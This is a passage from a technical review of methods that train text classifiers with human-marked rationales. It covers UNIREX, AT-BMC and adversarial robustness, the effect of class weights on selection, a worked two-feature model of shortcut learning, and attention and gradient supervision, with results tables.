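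The comprehensiveness loss stops falling once the deletion raises the class loss by *c*. In the example, the class loss on the full text is 0.05. If deleting "dull plot" raises it only to 0.10, because "lukewarm" still indicates the class, then with *c* = 1 the comprehensiveness loss is 0.95. It reaches zero when the deletion raises the class loss to 1.05. The sufficiency loss penalises a classifier that does worse on the selected tokens alone than on the full text. Unlike the token loss, both losses act directly on the classifier.

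Chan and colleagues tested the effect on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. Good rationales have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores.

| Training | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only, tokens scored afterwards by attribution | 93.8% | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Human marks, separate encoders | 94.9% | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| Human marks and faithfulness losses, separate encoders | 93.8% | 0.319 | 0.167 |
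| Human marks and faithfulness losses, shared encoder | 93.7% | 0.302 | 0.113 |

Training on human marks alone barely improved faithfulness. This is expected with separate encoders, because a model that only learns to imitate annotators has no connection to the classifier. The comparison doesn't include a shared encoder trained on marks without the faithfulness losses, which is the most relevant case here. Adding those losses clearly improved faithfulness and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the losses train the model on the same quantities that the test measures.

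Across five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest baselines by 32.9 percent on a composite of accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. Before combining the measures, Chan and colleagues rescaled each one so that the worst method in the comparison got 0 and the best got 1. The percentage therefore depends on which methods they included, and the raw scores are more informative.

### AT-BMC: marks that depend on the class

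In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) built a more elaborate version of the parallel design. They named it AT-BMC, for adversarial training and boundary match constraint, and tested it on film reviews and MultiRC.

Their film data contain 26,198 training reviews, of which only 1,200 have human marks. Suppose that *N* texts have class labels and *R* of them also have a gold mask. The model then maximises the sum of two log-likelihoods:

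Σ log p(class | text), over all *N* texts

Σ log p(mask | predicted class, text), over the *R* marked texts

The training objective splits into a sum for classes and a sum for masks because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a class and a mask together is the probability of the class times the probability of the mask given the class. An unmarked review adds nothing to the mask sum, so a developer can use every class label without marking every text.

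The mask depends on the class because a mixed review contains evidence for both classes, such as "superb photography" for positive and "dull plot" for negative. AT-BMC learns a vector for each class and adds the predicted class's vector to every token's vector before it extracts the rationale. Because the rationale is extracted after the prediction, it is useful to readers who want support for the model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. If the predicted class is wrong, the extraction will target evidence for the wrong class.

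#### Choosing whole phrases

With the simple token loss, the head labels each token separately. It might give the words "dull and overlong" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then leave out "and". AT-BMC instead uses a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores a whole sequence of labels by adding up a score for each token's label and a score for each pair of neighbouring labels. It then picks the sequence with the highest total.

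In this example, marking "and" lowers a mask's score by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If each switch between marked and unmarked lowers the score by 0.5, the mask 1 0 1 loses 1.0 for its two switches. The mask 1 1 1 loses only 0.41 for marking "and", so the CRF marks the whole phrase.

The boundary match constraint adds another training task. Two small layers predict which tokens start a marked phrase and which end one, and a third predicts whether a start and an end belong together. The CRF still produces the final mask. The boundary task affects the mask only through the encoder, by making the representations of words at the edge of a phrase more distinct from those of their neighbours.

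#### Adversarial training

To show why they wanted a more robust classifier, Li and colleagues changed some names and a year in a positive review, turning "George Sanders" into "Halo Sanders" and 1940 into 988. BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, although the reviewer's praise was unchanged.

AT-BMC trains against such failures in two ways. First, it creates extra training texts by changing names, places and numbers, but only outside the human-marked rationale, where changes have little risk of altering the text's class. Second, at each training step, it searches for a tiny change to the vectors representing the input tokens that raises the class loss as much as possible, and trains the model to classify correctly despite that change. A further loss term keeps the predicted probabilities similar with and without the change.

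Here are the results, averaged over three runs for the AT-BMC models. The joint model by Pruthi and colleagues also predicts the class first and then extracts a rationale to match. That model and most versions of AT-BMC use BERT-base.

| Model | Film accuracy | Film token F1 | MultiRC accuracy | MultiRC token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model by Pruthi and colleagues | 93.2 | 46.3 | 65.4 | 47.8 |
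| AT-BMC | 94.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 57.3 |
| – without class vectors | 93.7 | 49.8 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| – without boundary matching | 93.8 | 47.4 | 67.2 | 55.7 |
| – without either kind of adversarial training | 93.1 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| AT-BMC with RoBERTa-large | 95.8 | 59.6 | 76.4 | 64.8 |

The gain in classification seems to come mostly from adversarial training. Without it, AT-BMC is no more accurate than the earlier joint model on film reviews and less accurate on MultiRC. Boundary matching mainly improves the rationales, adding 3.2 points of token F1 on film reviews but only 0.2 points of accuracy. A larger encoder helps more than any of the additions. Li and colleagues didn't test a version trained without human marks, so we can't tell from the table how much the marks contribute to accuracy.

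Some of the remaining disagreement between the model and the annotators comes from incomplete annotation, which accounted for 24 percent of the errors in 50 film reviews that Li and colleagues examined. In one review, the model selected both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotator had marked only the first. The most common error, at 48 percent, was selecting scattered small fragments that overlapped with the human marks, so the CRF and boundary matching had not fully solved the fragmentation they were meant to prevent.

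#### What reduced the attack success rate

AT-BMC's most striking result is its resistance to attack. Li and colleagues ran three attack programs on 100 film reviews each. The programs search for small changes to a review, such as synonym swaps, that change the classifier's answer. A program's success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that it overturned.

| Attack program | Plain BERT | Joint model by Pruthi and colleagues | AT-BMC |
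|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.9% (1 still correct) | 90.2% (9) | 57.7% (22) |
| TextBugger | 90.0% (9) | 67.0% (31) | 26.9% (38) |
| PWWS | 96.7% (3) | 95.7% (4) | 26.9% (38) |

The fall from 96 to 27 percent that Li and colleagues highlight is for the PWWS attack. They credit adversarial training, which is surely the main cause. The rationales don't seem to explain the fall, because the earlier joint model also trained on human marks and PWWS still overturned 95.7 percent of its correct predictions. However, Li and colleagues didn't attack versions of AT-BMC with single components removed, so the evidence is a comparison between two different models. Joint training may have helped against TextBugger, where the earlier joint model kept 31 correct answers and BERT kept 9.

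The attack success rate of 26.9 percent also does not fit the reported test accuracy of 94 percent. If 38 reviews were still correct after the attack, that rate implies that AT-BMC classified only 52 of the 100 correctly beforehand, since (52 − 38) / 52 = 0.269. The TextFooler figures also imply 52. If 94 had been correct beforehand, the success rate would be 60 percent. The number of reviews still correct after the attack is the safer comparison, and a rise from 3 to 38 is still a large improvement.

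Even so, a classifier could resist synonym swaps and still rely on a shortcut, for example by recognising every paraphrase of "received a lukewarm response" and relying on all of them. Attacks that insert misleading text are a more direct test of whether a classifier relies on shortcuts.

### Why equal weights are a poor objective

The ordinary token loss gives every token the same weight, so it penalizes missing a crucial word no more than marking an irrelevant one. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2022) argues that this is the wrong objective for improving classification.

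They first tested how much a classifier could gain from perfect marks. They trained BERT on full texts and tested it on only the text that annotators had marked. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 73.9 percent on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2 to 89.4 percent on FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 percent on e-SNLI.

Accuracy fell on e-SNLI partly because the shortened texts looked unlike the texts used in training. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full and shortened texts, its accuracy on the marked words became nearly perfect. They suspect this is because e-SNLI's marking rules differ by class, so the pattern of marks reveals the answer. On MultiRC, BERT still got over 20 percent of the answers wrong after the same training, so even a selector that matched the annotators' marks perfectly would not solve the task.

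Next they randomly deleted marked tokens from the MultiRC rationales. The advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40 percent were gone, so a selector needs a recall of at least 60 percent to be useful on this dataset. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the required recall was above 90 percent.

This helps explain why a standard pipeline trained on human marks did so poorly on MultiRC. Its selector's recall was 52.9 percent, below the threshold, and the pipeline's accuracy was 67.0 percent, below plain BERT's 68.1. The argument applies mainly to pipelines, where the predictor doesn't receive tokens that the selector misses, whereas the class head in the parallel design still does.

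#### Four changes

Carton and colleagues then tried four changes to the pipeline:

- **Class weights** multiply the loss on marked tokens by 3 or 5.
- **Sentence-level selection** averages the selector's scores over each sentence and keeps or drops the sentence as a whole.
- **Importance embeddings** stop hiding the unselected tokens. The predictor receives the whole text, with one learned vector added to the selected tokens and another to the rest.
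- **Selective supervision** applies the token loss only when the predictor gets the class right from the human rationale alone.

Class weights also reduce the damage from missing marks. With equal weights, the head leaves out a word like "overlong" if annotators mark it in only four out of ten similar places. With a weight of 5 on marked tokens, the probability that minimizes the loss for such a word rises from 0.4 to (5 × 0.4) / (5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.77, so the head selects the word at a cut-off of 0.5.

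The drawback is that the head now selects any word that annotators mark more than one time in six. For example, it includes "lukewarm" in the rationale if a quarter of annotators accept the word as evidence. A developer who cares more about reducing shortcuts than about accuracy on familiar data may not want that tradeoff.

Carton and colleagues trained models with 72 combinations of settings on each of MultiRC and FEVER, and 36 on e-SNLI. The table compares the best of them with the baselines. Recall refers to the selected tokens.

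| Dataset | Plain BERT | Pipeline, no marks | Pipeline with marks (recall) | Best modified model (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% (52.9) | 71.2% (78.4) |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% (76.7) | 91.5% (79.1) |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% (76.0) | 90.1% (86.2) |

The gains over plain BERT are 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points, and the last is not statistically significant. The best of 72 models will score well partly by luck, so the average effect of each change across all the models is a better guide. Carton and colleagues estimated these effects by regression. Class weights added 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Importance embeddings added 1.2 and 0.6 points on those datasets but lowered the score on e-SNLI by 1.0. Sentence-level selection clearly helped only on MultiRC, where it added 1.5 points.

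All three winning models used importance embeddings, so none of them kept the pipeline's guarantee. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that rationales from such a model are only weak evidence of what the predictor used. Their best results therefore come from a design close to the parallel one, with the predicted marks as an extra input to the classifier.

Selective supervision had no significant effect on MultiRC and lowered performance by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. On FEVER, the selector's token F1 fell from 79.0 to 61.2 on texts where the human rationale was enough to get the class right, although selective supervision should have improved its marks at least on those texts. Carton and colleagues suggest that discarding rationales left too little training data.

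It may also be a mistake to judge a rationale by its sufficiency, meaning whether it is enough on its own. Kamp and colleagues trained token classifiers on six datasets, starting from four pretrained language models, and found no correlation between how sufficient the rationales were and how well the classifiers learned to find them. They conclude that sufficiency is a poor guide to which information to prioritise in training.

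In all three of Carton and colleagues' datasets, the task is to judge whether a passage supports a claim or an answer to a question, and the deciding facts often appear in one place. Film reviewers usually repeat their verdict in several places, so missing one of them should do less harm. The case for favouring recall may therefore be weaker for sentiment, which Carton and colleagues did not test.

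## Why evidence labels can weaken a shortcut, and what has to hold

In most joint models the class head can use the whole text, so it isn't obvious why learning to mark the evidence should make the head rely less on the rest of the text. Yue and colleagues write that the shortcut problem "can be eased" once training includes real rationales, but they don't describe how. The mechanism can be worked out by hand in a model with only two features.

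### Two features that always agree

Suppose that a film review has two features, each either +1 or −1. The evidence *e* is the reviewer's own verdict, and the shortcut *s* is the opinion of other critics that the review reports. In the training data, both always match the label. The classifier computes the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of a positive review divided by the probability of a negative one:

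log-odds = a · e + b · s

Training adjusts the weights a and b. Since both features match the label, the loss on every review is log(1 + exp(−(a + b))).

This loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all give the correct class a probability of 0.98, so which pair the model learns depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The two effects are equal here, so weights that start at zero stay equal. If training stops when the sum reaches 4, both weights are 2.

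A test review's author might love a film that other critics disliked. The log-odds are then 2 − 2 = 0, so the probability is 0.5. The classifier made no mistakes in training, but it favors neither label when the features point to opposite ones.

A few exceptions in the training data would help a lot. If the shortcut is wrong in one review out of ten, *a* can keep growing because the evidence is always right, but *b* levels off at about 1.1 (half the natural logarithm of 9). Increasing *b* further would worsen the fit on the exception more than it would improve the fit on the other nine reviews.

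Larger networks don't reliably correct themselves in this way. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial data with one real feature and one shortcut. Linear models relied on the shortcut about as much as they should have. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer could rely more on the shortcut than on the real feature, even when the shortcut predicted the label less well, provided it was easier to extract. Multiplying a feature by a larger number was one way to make it easier to extract.

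### Turning the shortcut down

The same lever works in the other direction. Suppose that a fixed gate multiplies the shortcut by 0.1 before it reaches the classifier:

log-odds = a · e + b · (0.1 · s)

The loss now depends on a + 0.1b. Changing *b* has a tenth of its previous effect, so *b* grows a tenth as fast as *a*, and b = 0.1a. The shortcut therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.1a = 0.01a to the log-odds, because the gate both shrinks the feature and slows the growth of its weight.

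The table shows the result for several gates, with training again stopping at log-odds of 4:

| Gate on the shortcut | a | b | Log-odds after flipping the shortcut | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gate) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 0.40 | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |

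A gate of 0.1 works almost as well as removing the shortcut altogether, but a gate of 0.9 does little.

These figures assume plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for models like BERT, rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so the two weights would grow at about the same speed. The gate would then reduce only the shortcut's contribution to the output, not how fast its weight grows. With a gate of 0.1, flipping the shortcut would leave log-odds of 3.27, which is still a confident correct answer.

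A human mask resembles a gate that is 1 for the evidence and 0 for everything else. A pipeline literally applies such a gate when it blanks out the unselected tokens, but its selector has to compute the gate for each new text and can get it wrong.

### A token head beside the class head

The gate can be replaced with a token head that learns to mark the evidence. The head has its own weights, and neither *a* nor *b* appears in the token loss, so if the two features are fixed, adding this loss doesn't change the classifier. Both weights still end at 2. Flipping the shortcut still leaves log-odds of zero, so the model could mark every rationale perfectly and still do no better than chance when the features disagree.

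In a real network the features are not fixed, because both heads use the same encoder and the token loss helps to shape it. To include this, let the encoder multiply the evidence by *u* and the shortcut by *v*:

log-odds = a · u · e + b · v · s

For given values of *u* and *v*, gradient descent makes *a* and *b* proportional to them, so the two features contribute in proportion to u² and v². If the token loss makes the evidence twice as strong as the shortcut in the encoder, the evidence contributes four times as much. Flipping the shortcut then lowers the log-odds from 4 to 2.4. This is the best case for joint training, and it requires no gate.

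But the token loss does not guarantee this outcome. To give "lukewarm" a low score, the token head must distinguish reported opinions from the reviewer's own, which may lead the encoder to represent reported opinions more distinctly. If the shortcut ends up twice as strong as the evidence, flipping it leaves −2.4, and the classifier predicts the wrong label with high confidence.

Encoders tend to keep information about shortcuts even when their predictions improve. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A known shortcut is to answer yes if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Some training methods discourage this by giving less weight to examples that a deliberately weak model already gets right. With one such method, accuracy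 on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 38.9 to 75.3 percent. Yet a linear classifier given only BERT's vector for the pair also got better at detecting the overlap, improving from 88.8 to 93.6 percent. These methods don't use rationales, but the result shows that a model can rely less on a shortcut without representing it less.

Two other studies also suggest that the last layer matters a great deal. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks keep shortcut features in their representations after they have learned the real ones well, and the last-layer weights on the shortcuts stay stable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that even image classifiers that rely heavily on a shortcut have often learned the real features. Retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts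 the label, was enough to reduce that reliance. In the two-feature model, this means correcting *a* and *b* without changing *u* and *v*, which a token head does not do.

#### When a second task does change the classifier

A second task can still help if the shared layer has limited capacity. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, examined a linear model much like the one above, with one shared layer and two heads. The second task was to reconstruct the input from a noisy copy, and it was designed to favor the real feature. When they capped the shared layer's total weight at 0.1, the two features had to compete for weight, and the real one got more. With a cap of 10, the layer had room for both features, and the shortcut could still get the larger share.

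BERT is far larger, so it probably has room for both too. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the activations of the shared layer as well as adding the second task. Without the penalty, the second task made no difference on a dataset of bird images, but on a text dataset it raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 51.6 to 58.3 percent, with a spread of about six points between runs.

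The most encouraging case comes from reinforcement learning. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a simulated room to pick the odd one out of several objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the reward did not favour any one feature. In the test, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. Agents trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour. Other agents also had to predict a sentence during training that explained the correct choice, always by the same feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time, even without explanations.

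An extra output can therefore break a perfect tie through shared features alone. A token head on BERT may help less, for two reasons. To predict the explanation, the agents had to work out whether an object's shape was unique, which is the same computation that the choice required. But a network can mark "dull plot" as evidence without computing the review's verdict. BERT also starts from pretrained features, many of which can serve as shortcuts from the first training step.

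### What has to hold

The gate worked because it weakened the shortcut, it let through enough evidence to determine the label, and the features could affect the prediction only through it. With real annotations and models, any of these conditions can fail.

#### The shortcut lies outside the rationale

If annotators mark the shortcut along with the evidence, the gate lets both through and the weights are equal again. If they mark the shortcut but miss the evidence, the marks do harm. With a gate of 1 on the shortcut and 0.1 on the evidence, the log-odds are −3.92 after a flip.

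Group names in hate speech often fail this condition. The name may well be part of what makes a particular post hateful, but if annotators mark it, a classifier that treats the name itself as a sign of hate will also match their marks.

Negation causes a similar problem. Mendelson and Belinkov cite earlier work on SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset to which e-SNLI adds human marks. That work found "nobody" and "no" among the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction. If one sentence describes a man asleep on a bench and the other is "Nobody is sleeping", an annotator should mark "nobody". But the word is a shortcut if the classifier answers "contradiction" whenever it appears. The mark shows that the word mattered in one text, not what the classifier should conclude from it in others.

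Some shortcuts can't be marked at a particular place in the text. Word overlap, for example, is a relation between two sentences, and the overlapping words may also be the evidence. Text length can also be a shortcut, and a mask over individual words can't exclude it.

#### The rationale suffices for the label

Suppose the marks miss the verdict in a fifth of the training reviews, so that *e* is 0 and only the shortcut predicts the label. These reviews don't affect *a*, but they push *b* up for as long as training continues, because nothing else can lower their loss. A gate of 0.1 delays the problem but doesn't prevent it, since *b* can still reach 20, at which point the shortcut adds 2 to the log-odds.

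A gate of zero prevents the classifier from using the shortcut, but it also leaves the classifier with no basis for a prediction in reviews where the marked evidence is insufficient. Excluding the shortcut therefore lowers accuracy on familiar data, by an amount that depends on how common those reviews are.

A mark that covers only "dull" in "never dull" is worse, because the gate then blocks the word that reverses the meaning.

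#### The prediction depends on the selection

A token head beside the class head does not meet this condition, because the class head can still make predictions without using the marks. Several studies of related methods have found models that achieve a low explanation loss without changing what they rely on.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested a method related to joint training in which the model outputs a label and then a free-text rationale. They used six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. The rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on sentence pairs when there was little training data. With more data, most of the models did worse on test pairs chosen to make the usual shortcuts fail. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, though the larger BART and GPT-2 models generally benefited.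 Since the model produces the rationale after the label, the label doesn't have to depend on it.

Training on altered text, rather than blanked-out text, can also create the dependence. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) use human marks to decide which parts of an input may vary, and train the model to keep its prediction when those parts change. In the two-feature model, one could add a copy of every review with the shortcut flipped and the label unchanged. The average loss is then the same for *b* and −*b*, so gradient descent from zero leaves *b* at zero. The classifier needs no gate and can still read the whole text. This approach requires the shortcut to lie outside the rationale, and the changes to the unmarked text must not alter the true label. Annotators often stop marking early, so some of the unmarked text will be evidence,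 and changing it could change the true label.

### When explanations help a model learn

Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three uses of an explanation: as a target that the model learns to output, as an additional input, and as a prior (a constraint on the model's weights). A token head uses marks as targets, whereas a gate is closer to a prior. None of the studies they review found that using free-text explanations as targets improved performance on the task itself. They suggest that a pretrained model may already have the knowledge in an explanation or be able to learn it from the labels.

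Explanations should be most useful when a shortcut always agrees with the evidence, because the labels cannot be used to tell the two apart. The longer version of the work, Hase and Bansal (2021), tests this case with artificial data. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers appears more often, for example whether there are more 80s than 40s. A second pair, such as 17 and 27, is a distractor. The first two entries in the list determine both pairs and which pair counts, but this rule is hard to learn from labels. An explanation lists the four numbers in the two pairs, and the classifier receives explanations from related training examples as extra input.

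At first, adding explanations to 5,000 training examples raised accuracy from about 62 to 98 percent. Training on 50,000 examples without explanations reached only 87 percent.

Hase and Bansal then made the distractor agree with the real pair every time in training but only half the time in the test. Accuracy fell to around 75 percent. A classifier that weighted the two pairs equally would get this score, because it would be right when the pairs agreed and would guess when they didn't.

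Shortening the explanations to the two numbers that mattered did not help, even when the pairs were uncorrelated in training, so the perfect tie can't be the whole reason for the failure. Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation can break a tie only if the model can already interpret it. A person would take two numbers offered as an explanation to mean "count these", but the network received them as two more numbers at the end of a list. A gate avoids this problem because the developer builds the interpretation into the model.

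"When Can Models Learn From Explanations?" found no significant gains from explanations on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. With all of e-SNLI's training data, explanations raised accuracy from 91.06 to 91.41 percent, well within the margin of error. On TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two entities, doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples without explanations added 1.3 points. The paper attributes the lack of gains to at least one of six conditions not being met. The most general is that the explanation must make relevant information easier to infer than it is from the text alone. Others concern the retrieval of explanations, such as whether an explanation written for one text is useful for another. However, these were ordinary test sets, in which a shortcut is as useful as it was in training, so a model could have stopped relying on one without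 gaining any accuracy.

### Do sufficient rationales help more?

If a rationale has to suffice for the label, the most sufficient rationales might help most. Kamp and colleagues, who had found sufficient rationales no easier for token classifiers to learn, also tested whether they improve classification. They divided their six datasets into 14 tasks and trained text classifiers on each, using the same four language models (110 to 160 million parameters) and an extra loss that pulled the last layer's attention towards the marked tokens. They measured sufficiency with the deletion test, as the drop in the gold class's probability when everything except the rationale is deleted.

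Sufficiency also did not reliably predict how much attention supervision helped. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient rationales seemed to benefit more (correlation −0.49, where a lower score means a more sufficient rationale), but with six datasets this could easily be chance.

Contrary to their expectation, Kamp and colleagues found that the classifiers were generally more accurate on the individual texts with the highest scores, where the rationale alone was least sufficient. This follows partly from how the score is calculated. With two classes, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the classifier gives the gold class a probability above 0.5 when it reads the full text, which makes the prediction correct. Likewise, a score below −0.5 guarantees an error. The pattern at the extremes is therefore little evidence about the rationales.

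The results also don't refute the argument that a rationale must be sufficient to determine the label. The deletion test measures how a classifier trained on full texts responds to fragments, which can differ from whether a fragment determines the label. And even a sufficient rationale can't help much if the prediction doesn't depend on it, and attention supervision doesn't ensure that it does.

The effect of attention supervision varied by model. The table includes results for AURC-8, a dataset for detecting whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Its test sentences come either from the training topics or from new ones. The F1 scores are for classifiers without attention supervision, and the percentages show how supervision changed them.

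| Model | Tasks with a higher average, of 14 | Of these, consistent over runs | Same topics | New topics | Token classifier's F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 0.808 (+1%) | 0.692 (+14%) | 0.61 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 0.741 (−7%) | 0.712 (−7%) | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 0.733 (+1%) | 0.702 (−3%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 0.677 (−1%) | 0.674 (−3%) | 0.68 |

Only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task show a consistent gain, and six show a consistent loss. Each result comes from only three training runs, so "consistent" is a weak standard. The 14 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because eight of them involve detecting whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name, and the rationale is that phrase or name.

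BERT's result on AURC-8 matches the two-feature model's prediction if topic vocabulary is the shortcut. Words about wages help identify arguments about wages, so discouraging the classifier from using them gains little on familiar topics. Those words are useless on new topics, where attention supervision cut BERT's shortfall from about 12 points to 3. But none of the other three models improved on new topics. Kamp and colleagues also didn't check which words BERT stopped using, which a test with a planted cue could have shown more directly.

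The last column gives another reason not to judge a model by how well it marks evidence. On new topics, ModernBERT was the best of the four at finding the argument's words, yet supervising its attention slightly lowered its classification score. BERT was the worst at finding them and the only one whose classification score rose. The token classifiers were separate models, so these results don't test joint training. Kamp and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Pruthi and colleagues, in which attention supervision worked better than training on both tasks together. They suggest that either the token classifier learned too little from the marks or the class prediction made too little use of what it learned.

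## Supervising attention and attributions with the same labels

A token head is an extra output that the class head can make its prediction without using. The main alternative, explanation regularisation, adds no output. It derives an importance score for each token from the classifier's own computation and trains the classifier to match these scores to the human mask. If the scores accurately reflect how the model made its prediction, changing them should change what the prediction depends on.

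### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues used an early version of this idea, called contrast examples. They reasoned that a classifier should be less confident in its answer once the evidence is removed. For each phrase the annotator had highlighted, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and required the classifier to favour the correct class more strongly on the original than on the copy.

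Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Write w for the weights, x for the review, v for the copy and y for the label, which is +1 or −1. Training looks for small weights that satisfy two constraints, and it can violate either one at a cost:

y · (w · x) ≥ 1

y · (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

The first constraint is the usual one for such a classifier, and the second is the contrast constraint, with a margin μ. The review and its copy differ only in the highlighted phrase, so the weights of all the other words cancel out. If the phrase is "dull and overlong" in a negative review, the weights of those three words must add up to a sufficiently negative number.

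"Lukewarm" doesn't appear in the contrast constraint, but the constraint can still reduce its weight. In the two-feature model, with weight *a* on the evidence and *b* on the shortcut, the first constraint requires a + b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are 0.5 and 0.5. The contrast constraint adds a ≥ μ. With μ = 0.8, the smallest weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the classifier is still right when the shortcut indicates the wrong class. With μ = 1, the shortcut gets no weight. But Zaidan and colleagues chose μ for its accuracy on held-out reviews from the same source, where a shortcut is as useful as in training, so nothing in their procedure favoured a μ large enough to remove one.

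They also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than training on everything except those phrases, so the unmarked text contained a lot of predictive information. Some of it was probably evidence that the annotator skipped, and some may have been shortcuts, but this experiment can't separate the two.

The comprehensiveness loss in UNIREX is a version of the same idea for neural networks.

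### Choosing which attention weights to train

Most later work trains the importance scores directly, and attention weights are the easiest scores to get. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For every position in the text, each head computes weights that sum to one and uses them to mix the vectors from all positions. The classification head uses the vector of the special marker in front of the text, so researchers usually take the marker's attention weights as the importance scores.

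That still leaves 144 heads to choose from. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) and *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) both averaged the heads of the last layer. Other work has trained a single head in a middle layer.

The mask also needs rescaling so that it sums to one, like the attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues divided the target attention equally among the marked tokens and gave every other token a tiny constant. Ignoring that constant, the target for "dull plot , lukewarm reviews elsewhere", with "dull plot" marked, is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.

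The next choice is how to measure the distance from this target. Suppose the marker's attention is 0.30 on "dull", 0.10 on "plot", 0.05 on the comma, 0.40 on "lukewarm", 0.10 on "reviews" and 0.05 on "elsewhere". The table compares three common losses on this pattern and two variations, each of which has 40 percent of the attention on the marked words. The first loss, KL divergence, sums target × log(target / attention) over the tokens.

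| Attention pattern | KL divergence | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.06 | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| Same, but each unmarked token gets 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Same as the first, but "dull" gets 0.39 and "plot" 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.071 | 0.20 |

KL divergence doubles when one marked word is nearly ignored, but it stays the same whether the rest of the attention falls on "lukewarm" or is spread thinly. Squared error is higher when the rest is concentrated on "lukewarm". Absolute error depends only on the total share of attention that the marked words receive, as long as none of them exceeds its target.

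A token head needs a loss on the unmarked tokens too, but attention doesn't, because raising the marked tokens automatically lowers the others.

Joshi and colleagues compared six losses. One, the order loss, requires only that every marked token rank above every unmarked one. None of the six significantly improved accuracy on test data from the training source, for either film-review sentences or sentence pairs. Differences appeared mainly on data from new sources. Absolute error did best overall for sentiment, and they suggest that it is strict enough to provide a useful training signal without forcing all marked words to count equally. But the choice of loss hardly mattered when they supervised attention. Accuracy on full-length film reviews was between 94.8 and 96.7 percent with all six losses, compared with 89.8 percent without supervision. That baseline varied by almost seven points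 over only three runs.

### Using gradients instead

Attention weights show how a layer mixes its vectors, which isn't the same as how much a word affects the class. Gradient-based scores measure that effect more directly. The simplest, input × gradient, multiplies a token's vector by the rate at which the class score changes as that vector changes.

In the two-feature model, the rate for the shortcut is *b*, so its input × gradient score is b · s. Penalising this score therefore penalises *b* directly, which a token loss does not do. Suppose that training minimises log(1 + exp(−(a + b))) + λb². As *a* grows, the first term pushes *b* up less and less, so the penalty pulls *b* towards zero even though the shortcut agrees with the label in every training review.

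In BERT, the gradient runs through every layer, so training on it constrains the whole network. This training takes more computation because it requires a gradient of a gradient. The gradient-based score also measures only the effect of very small changes to the input, so deleting a low-scoring word can still change the prediction a lot.

### Attention supervision against a token head

Pruthi and colleagues compared attention supervision with a token head directly, using the film reviews and highlights that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. Both methods started from BERT-base, and neither received highlights at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of training reviews:

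| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Class labels and a token head | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Class labels and attention supervision | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

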